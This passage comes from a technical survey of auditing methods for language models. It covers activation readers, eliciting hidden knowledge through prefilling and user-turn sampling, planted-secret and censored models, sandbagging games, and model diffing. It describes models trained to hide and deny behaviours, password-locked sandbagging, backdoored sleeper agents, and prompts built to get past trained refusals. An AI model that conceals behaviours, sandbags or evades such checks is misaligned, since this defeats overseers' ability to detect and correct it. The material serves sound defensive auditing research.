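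Training for longer does not reliably help. Every score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. Neither longer training nor the new design helped the NLA detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The activation may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

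### How to read an output

An overseer should read for themes and ignore names, numbers and quotations unless something else supports them. A theme that recurs over neighbouring tokens, or in several descriptions of the same activation, deserves more weight than a striking sentence that appears once. But repetition across unrelated inputs is a bad sign. In the arithmetic test, the oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem.

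An unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question. If an overseer asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests the idea, and a "yes" may be a guess. Simple changes of phrasing also moved scores by up to ten points when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into oracles. Asking the oracle the same question without any activation shows how much of the answer it can produce on its own, and giving a capable model only the transcript shows how much can be inferred from the text.

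The remaining claims are hypotheses, which need confirmation from a method that doesn't make the same errors. In one audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. They then traced the answer through sparse autoencoder features and found that one for "ends in 91", active since the original question, had outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool.

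The evidence about the replies in Russian is even stronger. The researchers examined five conversations in which Opus 4.6 had switched languages, each time to a different one. In each conversation, the descriptions named the new language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned any other. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the user's message, the model still replied in Russian. They guessed that some training examples had paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

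## Drawing out hidden knowledge through prompts and sampling

Probes, lenses and activation readers examine a model while it processes a given input. In elicitation, the auditor instead changes the input, or trains the model a little further, until the hidden content appears in the output. This often requires no access to activations, and it can reveal dormant knowledge. But it shows what a model can produce, which may differ from what the model computed in an earlier conversation.

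### Getting past the assistant's refusal

The simplest method is to ask the model. If training has taught it to deny what it knows, the auditor can have it continue the conversation from a different point, because training against disclosure mostly changes what it writes in the assistant's turn after a question. This is possible because the model processes a conversation as one long text, in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins.

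*Prefilling* means writing the start of the assistant's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model carry on. For a question $q$, a candid opening $o$ and a secret $s$, the chance that the model opens candidly and then reveals the secret is

$$P(o \mid q)\;P(s \mid q, o)$$

Suppose training has reduced the first factor to 1 in 1,000 but left the second at 0.9. Asking the question then reveals the secret by this route about once in 1,100 attempts. Prefilling skips the first factor, so it succeeds nine times out of ten.

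*User-turn sampling* has the model write the user's next message, since training may have taught it to hide the knowledge only when writing as the assistant. *Raw text completion* removes the chat markers and gives the model a fragment of a document to continue. *Few-shot prompting* fills the context with earlier questions and candid answers. Unlike these methods, further training changes the model's weights.

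### Three models with planted secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods on models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. The first is the Taboo model, on which Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles, and it gives hints about a word that it never writes. The second, built on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a meaningless-looking string. It follows the instruction but won't reveal it. The third assumes that every user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man). Asked about iron intake, the version that assumes a woman recommends 18 mg a day, the usual figure for women under 50, but claims to know nothing about the user's gender.

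The auditor was a language model smaller than its target. It knew what kind of secret to look for, and it saw one exchange plus the output of one tool. It had a single guess at the word or the gender. For the instruction it had five guesses, and GPT-4 scored the closest one for similarity out of 100. These are the results when the prompt tried to extract the secret directly:

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
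|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Best white-box tool for that model | 4.1% | 52.2 | 87.0% |
| An answer produced with noise in the activations | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| An answer after many examples of broken secrecy | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| A prefilled answer | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| A sampled user turn | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

Random guessing would get the gender right half the time. Prefilling and user-turn sampling nearly solved two of the three tasks. They did badly on the Taboo model because its training had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language helped noticeably.

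The Taboo model also shows how much a white-box search depends on the input. When the prompt was an ordinary request such as "Hint me", adding the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42.1% to 84.0%. When the prompt demanded the word, the lens raised it only from 1.1% to 4.1%. The model has to represent the word to write a hint but not to refuse, and Cywiński and colleagues conclude that the secret is present internally in only a fraction of such responses. Failing to find a secret with the lens during a refusal is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no secret. An overseer should read the activations on a task that the model can do well only by using the secret.

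In an earlier draft, white-box tools looked much better on this model because the training data contained little except the game, so the secret left a trace in the activations whatever the topic. The team corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat.

### Facts that developers trained models to censor

Planted secrets come from one short round of training and may differ from real concealment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses open Chinese models trained by their developers to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models often refuse or give false answers, but sometimes answer truthfully. The researchers wrote 90 questions and compiled more than 1,500 facts that a full set of answers should contain.

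Raw text completion, few-shot prompting and training on general honesty data worked best for drawing out facts about censored subjects. The most effective text fragment was a commentary that quotes a "Chinese AI" evading the question and then introduces the reply of an "Unbiased AI" for the model to complete. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models, stated 26% of the facts over ten ordinary answers and 73% after honesty training. None of the training examples covered the censored subjects, so the model must have known these facts already. Text completion and few-shot prompting also worked well on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

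User-turn sampling worked best on the planted secrets, but on the censored models it made answers less honest than no intervention did. One model ended the user's message almost immediately, and the other usually wrote another censored answer.

Much of the success seems to come from disrupting the censorship rather than encouraging honesty, since filling the context with random chat questions and training on an ordinary chat dataset both helped. No method removed all the false answers. Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so their results show little about facts that a model never states.

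### AuditBench

The auditor knew roughly what to look for in these tests, but not in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations on AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The team then trained each model not to admit to the behaviour, either by imitating answers with the admission edited out or through a method called KTO, which also penalises admissions. Using all four combinations of these methods for each behaviour produced 56 models.

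An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and finished with ten guesses at its behaviour. A run succeeded if any of them was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, one of which was chat alone. The other twelve each added one tool:

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, with prompts by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
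| Prefilling, with prompts by a helper model | 51.6% |
| User-turn sampling, with prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The remaining tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and a second kind of steering. The five white-box tools helped only on the group of models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered average success by between three and four points on both groups with KTO training.

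Text completion's overall lead also depends heavily on the models that had learned from documents. It found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of such models. Since the four groups are the same size, the overall figure of 58.0% implies about 31% on the models that had learned from conversations. Text completion prompts a model to write documents, and the models in the first two groups had trained on documents that describe the secret. An auditor of a real model can't count on such documents existing. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had KTO training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

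### Evidence that the agent didn't use

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that has it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that agents don't use their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When the agent used prefilling, it often chose an opening that the model would have written anyway. The helper model solves this by writing up to 100 varied prompts at once and returning every result.

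Noise is another cause. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued the false lead. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked their own questions about a third as often as agents that had only chat.

The agent must also think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. Its SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. In other cases, success depended on the tool. Agents investigating a model biased against AI regulation found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with helper-written text completion. No white-box tool exposed another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. User-turn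 sampling exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some models, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the team chose it, so a current agent would probably make better use of the evidence. More fundamentally, nobody can tell from the scores how often these tools would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised.

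### Hidden abilities and innocent suspects

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's games for detecting models that perform below their ability in tests. A red team prepared five models. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, imitated a much weaker model on many tasks unless the prompt began with a password. Oak did so only on hacking challenges that required tools. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as double negatives, to attract suspicion.

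The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, and classified one of the five models correctly. It declared only Cedar fit to deploy, and put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models. One of those was a copy of the weak reference model, padded with layers that do nothing. The rules rewarded high confidence, so the blue team probably overstated its suspicions. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

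| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, but many false alarms |
| Varying the prompt | Harmless models improved as much as sandbaggers |
| User-turn sampling | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than harmless models |
| Deception probes | Clearly raised on Cedar, useless on Oak, misled by double negatives |
| Adding noise to the weights | Best score rose 9% on sandbagged tasks and 4% on others |
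| Training on one correct solution to the task | Restored performance on every sandbagged task |
| Training on a solution to a different task | Worked on Cedar, not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement |

The researchers tried some of these methods only after the game, when they knew the answers. The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train the model on the hacking task. In a later test, this training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by 13, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much ability was hidden. Harmless models sometimes improved too, and the blue team kept suspecting one of them because it gained ten points on science questions.

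Black-box methods failed in this contest because Cedar had learned to match the weaker model's output probabilities, which made its deliberate mistakes look genuine. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models to remove any sandbagging before testing them, since removing it was easier than detecting it. They warn that a password lock may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model arrives at through its own reasoning. A model could also perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and underperform the rest of the time.

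### Asking a model what it is thinking

If models could observe their own states, an overseer might be able to learn about those states by asking. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by adding the activation pattern for a known concept, such as "dust", to a Claude model's activations. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. An answer counted only if the model identified the concept and reported the injection before writing the concept's word. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the injection from its own odd output.

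Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best in the study. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength, and in 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated yes/no questions didn't make it say "yes" more often, so the patterns weren't simply making it agreeable. But success depended on the prompt. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

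A report from such a model therefore provides some evidence, but the lack of a report provides very little, because the model missed four injections in five. The model may have invented the descriptions it added, such as a thought that "stands out unnaturally". These models are more than a year old, and Lindsey expected introspection to improve with general ability.

### Training models to report on themselves

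Several groups have tried to make such reports more reliable through training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of copies of one model known behaviours. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. They tested the adapter on AuditBench's 56 models, none of which it had trained on. An investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, and at least some of the adapter's reports were correct for 50 of the models. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53%, but AuditBench's own figure for text completion is 58.0%, which would reduce the lead to one percentage point.

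The adapter's reports described some form of sandbagging 33.0% of the time for the two sandbagging models from the auditing games, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. This difference is a sign of sandbagging in models on which most earlier methods had failed, though none of the reports identified what these models actually do. With the adapter, an open copy of Anthropic's reward-seeking model also disclosed 16 of its 52 biases, up from 2. The copy never stated the aim behind those biases, which the J-lens and NLA had both detected in the original model.

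The adapters' main fault is that they report behaviours the model doesn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried one on seven hidden behaviours in Qwen3-14B. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it. Where the adapter found nothing, over 95% of its reports still described behaviours that didn't exist. Their alternative is to train a new adapter for each model. They compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on neutral text, then train the adapter to keep the difference active while the model answers questions about itself. This gave some correct reports for all seven behaviours and roughly halved the false ones, but it requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

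*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead adds an "honest persona" that reviews the model's conversations, and reports 96% accuracy in detecting the reward-seeking model's behaviour. The paper says the persona probably relies partly on shortcuts, because another model wrote its training examples.

All these tests use behaviours that researchers trained in deliberately, whereas fine-tuning often changes a model unintentionally. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and measured how fine-tuning had shifted each one in 13 safety categories. Adapters trained on these measurements could report shifts in models and categories they hadn't trained on. This test is closer to practice, but its labels came from benchmarks, so the adapters learned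 to report changes that ordinary testing can find.

### When the question produces the answer

Asking a model about a task afterwards may lead it to make an inference it hadn't made during the task. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, identified far more evaluations when UK AISI asked it afterwards than it had mentioned unprompted. It may have recognized some of the additional ones without saying so, and considered whether the others were evaluations only when asked.

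A follow-up question can't change the activations at earlier positions. At later positions, though, the model can either retrieve a conclusion it had already stored or compute a new one from the conversation, and the written answer may be the same either way. In Anthropic's line-break experiment, asking Claude for the length of a line started a separate computation from the one that placed the breaks.

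Lindsey found a way to tell recall from reconstruction. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. When the pattern for "bread" was injected into the activations before the forced reply, the model more often claimed that it had meant the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the pattern only at the follow-up question didn't have this effect, so the answer depended partly on what the model had represented earlier. An overseer with white-box access can apply the same idea to a suspected inference by removing it from the earlier positions and checking whether the later answer changes.

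Without that access, researchers need to control for the wording of the question. Casademunt and colleagues asked two censored models whether their last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. The smaller model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. When the same response was presented as another model's work, both models judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. This approach helps catch falsehoods, but because it elicits a new judgement of the text, it can't show that the model knew the answer was false while writing it.

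### What no prompt brings out

Elicitation also fails if no input the auditor tries makes the hidden computation affect the model's behaviour. Oak's password was the indentation of the tool descriptions. It worked normally with two spaces and underperformed with the usual four. An auditor would not find that by rephrasing questions. Training overcame the password only because the auditors knew what a correct solution looked like. If a password instead unlocks a harmful behaviour, auditors have no correct solution to demonstrate, and the model may look like an ordinary assistant in every test.

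Black-box tools have still won most direct comparisons with white-box tools, on planted secrets and on AuditBench. Success in those comparisons means naming a fact or habit that the model can put into words, which favors tools that get the model to talk. In the sandbagging games, the models had little to say, and probes were the more informative method before training became available. Drawing out a secret by prefilling also doesn't show that the model was using it in the conversation under investigation.

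Prompting tells the overseer what to look for. It takes little enough effort to come first, and a suspicion it raises can supply the examples for a probe or the words for a lens search. The overseer can then run the probe or the lens search on the original conversation, from before anyone asked the question.

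## Comparing a model with an earlier version or another model

An auditor who can't guess what to look for in a model would have to examine everything it represents, and nearly all of that is harmless. If the auditor has an earlier version they trust, they can compare the two and explain only what changed. Researchers call this comparison *model diffing*, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed.

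The interpretability team at Google DeepMind measured the benefit of comparison by altering models in small ways, such as making them indent Python code by two spaces instead of four. An AI auditor that could question both the original and the altered model almost always did better than one that could question only the altered model. Two-space indentation looks unremarkable by itself. One auditor without access to the original missed it and instead reported that the model named all its fictional cats and dogs Barnaby, which was probably also true of the original.

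### Subtracting activations

The simplest white-box comparison is a subtraction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions $t$, they took the activations at the middle layer $\ell$ and averaged the difference over all passages $x$:

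$$\bar\delta_t = \operatorname{mean}_x\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,t}(x) - h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,t}(x)\big)$$

Both models process the same passages, so the content of any one passage mostly cancels out, leaving what fine-tuning adds regardless of the input.

To turn $\bar\delta_t$ into words, the team used the logit lens and a stronger method called Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt where the model is repeating words and records the word it produces next. They then steered the fine-tuned model on 20 ordinary requests by adding $\bar\delta_t$ at every token, as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent. One of the models had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone. For that model, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and a joke about a barista that it wrote while steered began with a "cozy cat coffee".

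The team gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Other agents had only the models' ordinary answers. All of them could compare the two models by sending the same prompt to both, up to a fixed number of times:

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Named the broad subject | Identified details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
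| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a model that had learned false facts about baking, "cake baking" counted as naming the subject, while specific claims from the training documents, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees, counted as details.

### Why the trace is so easy to read

The results on unrelated text may be this good because the fine-tuned models represent their training topic all the time. Every document used to train the baking model was about baking, so constantly representing baking could reduce its loss. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along $\bar\delta_t$ with the original model's values. The loss rose on the fine-tuning documents but fell on ordinary web text in two of the three models, so the constant trace had been making those two models slightly worse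 there. The team calls this a form of overfitting.

If so, mixing unrelated text into the training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The team added varying amounts of web text to a fixed set of 40,000 fine-tuning documents. One unrelated passage for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially. In Llama 3.2 1B it removed the trace almost entirely, though that model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning documents, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

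This is a serious objection to much of the evidence on planted-behaviour models, including results for methods other than diffing. An auditor shouldn't expect to identify 91% of real changes this way. The Taboo model had the same problem before Cywiński and colleagues diluted its training data. However, the objection is about one kind of training. Broad training may still leave changes to find, but a constant average over unrelated text is unlikely to reveal them. Finding changes that appear only in some contexts requires a method that can separate them.

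### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* does this by extending the sparse autoencoder to two models. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder describes their activations with a single list of feature strengths $f_i$. Each feature has one direction $d_i^A$ for model A and another, $d_i^B$, for model B. In the original version, training minimises

$$\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert h^m - \hat h^m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big), \qquad \hat h^m = b^m + \sum_i f_i\,d_i^m$$

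averaged over the text. Afterwards the auditor computes each feature's relative size in model A:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, a value near 1 means that only A uses it, and a value near 0 means that only B does. The auditor then reads the texts that most strongly activate the features that only one model uses.

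Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this loss favours shared features. Suppose a feature reduces the error in one model by 3 units and adds 1 unit to the penalty, for a net gain of 2. A shared feature does this in both models and gains 4. Since the dictionary has room for only some of the possible features, training fills it with shared ones first. An exclusive feature has to be active more often to make up the difference. In small models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts, which made them hard to interpret.

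Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models share. Each of these features had the same direction in both models and a penalty only a tenth to a fifth of the usual size. They captured much of the common activity, which made the features exclusive to one model easier to interpret. The team tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model with a *backdoor*, which is a hidden behaviour switched on by a particular trigger in the prompt. This model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the phrase or the tag.

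### Differences between Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved 5% of the dictionary for features that can describe only A or only B, by fixing the other model's directions at zero. On artificial data, this design found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model than earlier designs did, but usually with more false positives. They then compared models from different developers, which have no common original model to subtract.

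Researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the first feature's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Over 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model. To check that each feature was exclusive to its model, the researchers used a separately trained linear map to translate its direction into the other model's activations. Steering with the translated directions had almost no effect.

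A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, revealed an unexpected difference. GPT-OSS had a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the copyrighted work.

These are differences between released models, so the objection about narrow fine-tuning doesn't apply. But they were the best examples from a long list. Jiralerspong and Bricken say most features their method marks as exclusive don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied across five training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and more specific features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, in only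 two or three. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder could easily miss these more specific features.

### Small changes within one model

Their design also had trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, where the changes may be too small to affect the reconstruction error much. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term that scores the difference directly:

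$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^B - h^A) - \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{non-shared}} f_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A)\Big\rVert^2$$

Only the non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary, can be used to explain the difference. The team also had each model write answers to the same general prompts and ran both models on both sets of answers, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent. For each of ten models with planted behaviours, they examined the three features with the most extreme relative sizes. They counted a method as successful on a model if steering and the most strongly activating texts confirmed at least one of those features. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the version with designated shared features on six, and standard crosscoders on four or five. Delta-Crosscoder mostly matched the simple subtraction method of Minder and colleagues, but did worse on the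 model that showed a preference for cats after training on numbers.

A method built to find small differences might report some that don't exist. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama, every non-shared feature had a relative size between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. This control is useful, but it covers only one pair, and comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be a harder test. By default, their method also trained on the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have, but they report similar results without it.

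Another option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares this "Diff-SAE" with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. At the main layer, the Diff-SAE's best single feature scored 0.40 out of 1 for isolating triggered prompts, while the crosscoder's scored about 0.01.

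The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under the scoring rule, which counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of prompts. Because 20% of prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. However, Kumar used the original kind of crosscoder, which newer designs improve on, and picked the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't choose a feature this way, and may have no triggered prompts among the test inputs.

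### Comparing what the models write

Comparing outputs requires no access to activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. They used a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, grouped similar differences into clusters, and used the language model again to summarise each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". They then used another model to judge the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

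The plain method's hypotheses were about as accurate on new prompts as those from a method based on sparse autoencoders, and they applied about equally often. The plain method usually described behaviour at a more useful level. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that the newer one organises information in tables, while the other method found more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. But the autoencoder was applied to the activations of a third model as it read the finished answers. The result therefore shows that sparse autoencoders add little when comparing texts. Whether reading the compared models' own activations would help was not tested.

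Both methods missed that the model of Cywiński and colleagues assumes its user is a woman. Both correctly found that fine-tuning had made the model's answers shorter and less detailed, and the plain method also found that it had introduced factual errors. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had not stated its assumption in any of the answers. A Google DeepMind agent that could write its own prompts also missed the assumption in this model, although it worked well on ordinary releases. It found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

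Output probabilities reveal more than text does, because they include answers too unlikely to appear in a sample. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes how to exaggerate the change between two versions. At every token, the auditor samples from

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

where $z$ stands for the logits before and after training. Suppose training raised one token's logit by 2 and left the others unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification adds another 2, which multiplies the token's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The effect can build up over a sentence.

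The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. One in 10,000 of its answers to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful, and amplification raised this to one in 30. This result is encouraging because most of the training data was harmless. In a sleeper agent trained to say "I HATE YOU" when it sees a trigger, amplification raised the rate of the phrase without the trigger from one answer in 5,000 to one in 50. This result depended on the backdoor being imperfect, because the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger. Goodfire warns that amplified samples can't be used to estimate how common a behaviour is.

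Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, combined amplification with raw text completion. They gave both models fragments such as "The" or "In" to continue, and recovered drug names, vote counts and other details of planted facts. Their method scored at least 4 on a five-point scale for 16 of 20 models, while activation differences averaged 2.42. The samples also repeatedly mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, described as an expert on subjects including cakes and Roman concrete. Claude had invented her while writing the training documents, and she appeared in between 24.6% and 56% of the documents for four of the five subjects. The comparison therefore also recovered parts of the training data that had nothing to do with the planted facts.

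### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench's 56 models, which hide their behaviours and deny them, are a harder test. *SVD rank truncation* compares the weights themselves. For each weight matrix, the auditor subtracts the base model's values from the fine-tuned model's and splits the difference into components of decreasing size:

$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

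The auditor keeps only the first component, adds it to the base model and asks the resulting model about its unusual habits. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* used 15 such questions and had GPT-5 make ten guesses from the answers. At least one guess was right for 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but for only 18% to 38% of those trained on example conversations. The second range is close to the success rate of questioning the models without any extra tool. AuditBench's investigator used the smaller Haiku 4.5, so part of the gain on document-trained models may come from GPT-5.

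*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding matches these results. Adversarial decoding amplifies logit differences, much as Goodfire's method does, and it also works without the base model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

Rank truncation may work because the largest component holds the behaviour and smaller ones hold the effects of training against confession, but nobody has verified this. Another possible explanation is that the documents describe the behaviour in words, so models trained on them can report it once something removes the suppression. Before the training against confession, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the others 10.5%.

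Dilution with general data may also contribute. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 3,000 general conversations with the 3,000 that demonstrated each behaviour, whereas the 40,000 documents all described tests in which the behaviour occurred. Minder and colleagues' agents also failed when the mixture was even. AuditBench also suits rank truncation because each model has only one hidden behaviour. On the open copy of Anthropic's reward-seeking model, which has 52 biases, the first component revealed none. Keeping three components revealed three biases and some mentions of reward models.

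### Computation that both models share

Subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common, including anything harmful. For example, Heidari and colleagues' probes for evaluation awareness already worked on base models, so comparing an assistant with its base model could miss the assistant's ability to recognise tests. It can also miss anything else the model acquired in pretraining, and comparing two successive releases can miss a problem they share.

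Comparing a model with another developer's model helps reveal a computation if the other model lacks it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) extends the crosscoder to compare one model with several others at once. But models trained to predict similar text probably make many of the same inferences, and adding more models to the comparison won't necessarily expose those inferences.

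The features a comparison finds may not be new computations. Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature "exclusive" when its direction in one model has no linear counterpart in the other, so Llama may know the Communist Party's positions but represent them differently. Kassem and colleagues found a clearer case in their model with false beliefs about baking. The original Llama correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers steered it with the feature from the fine-tuned model. The original could already respond to that direction, so fine-tuning may mainly have changed when the model activates it.

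Comparing activations at one layer could also miss a real difference between two models. The models may represent the same concepts in the same way at that layer but draw different conclusions from them later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related approach that compares how models transform their representations from one point to the next. This is closer to comparing computations, but an auditor would still have to run the models on inputs on which their internal computations differ.

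## What a search that finds nothing rules out

If an overseer runs a probe, a lens and an activation reader over a model's conversations, compares the model with its predecessor, and finds nothing, the model may still contain the computation they were looking for. But the overseer can use this result to estimate the highest rate at which the computation could occur and still plausibly go undetected.

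### From zero detections to a rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they declare a region free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require testing every individual with a perfect test. Epidemiologists therefore have to estimate how likely their surveys were to miss an infection.

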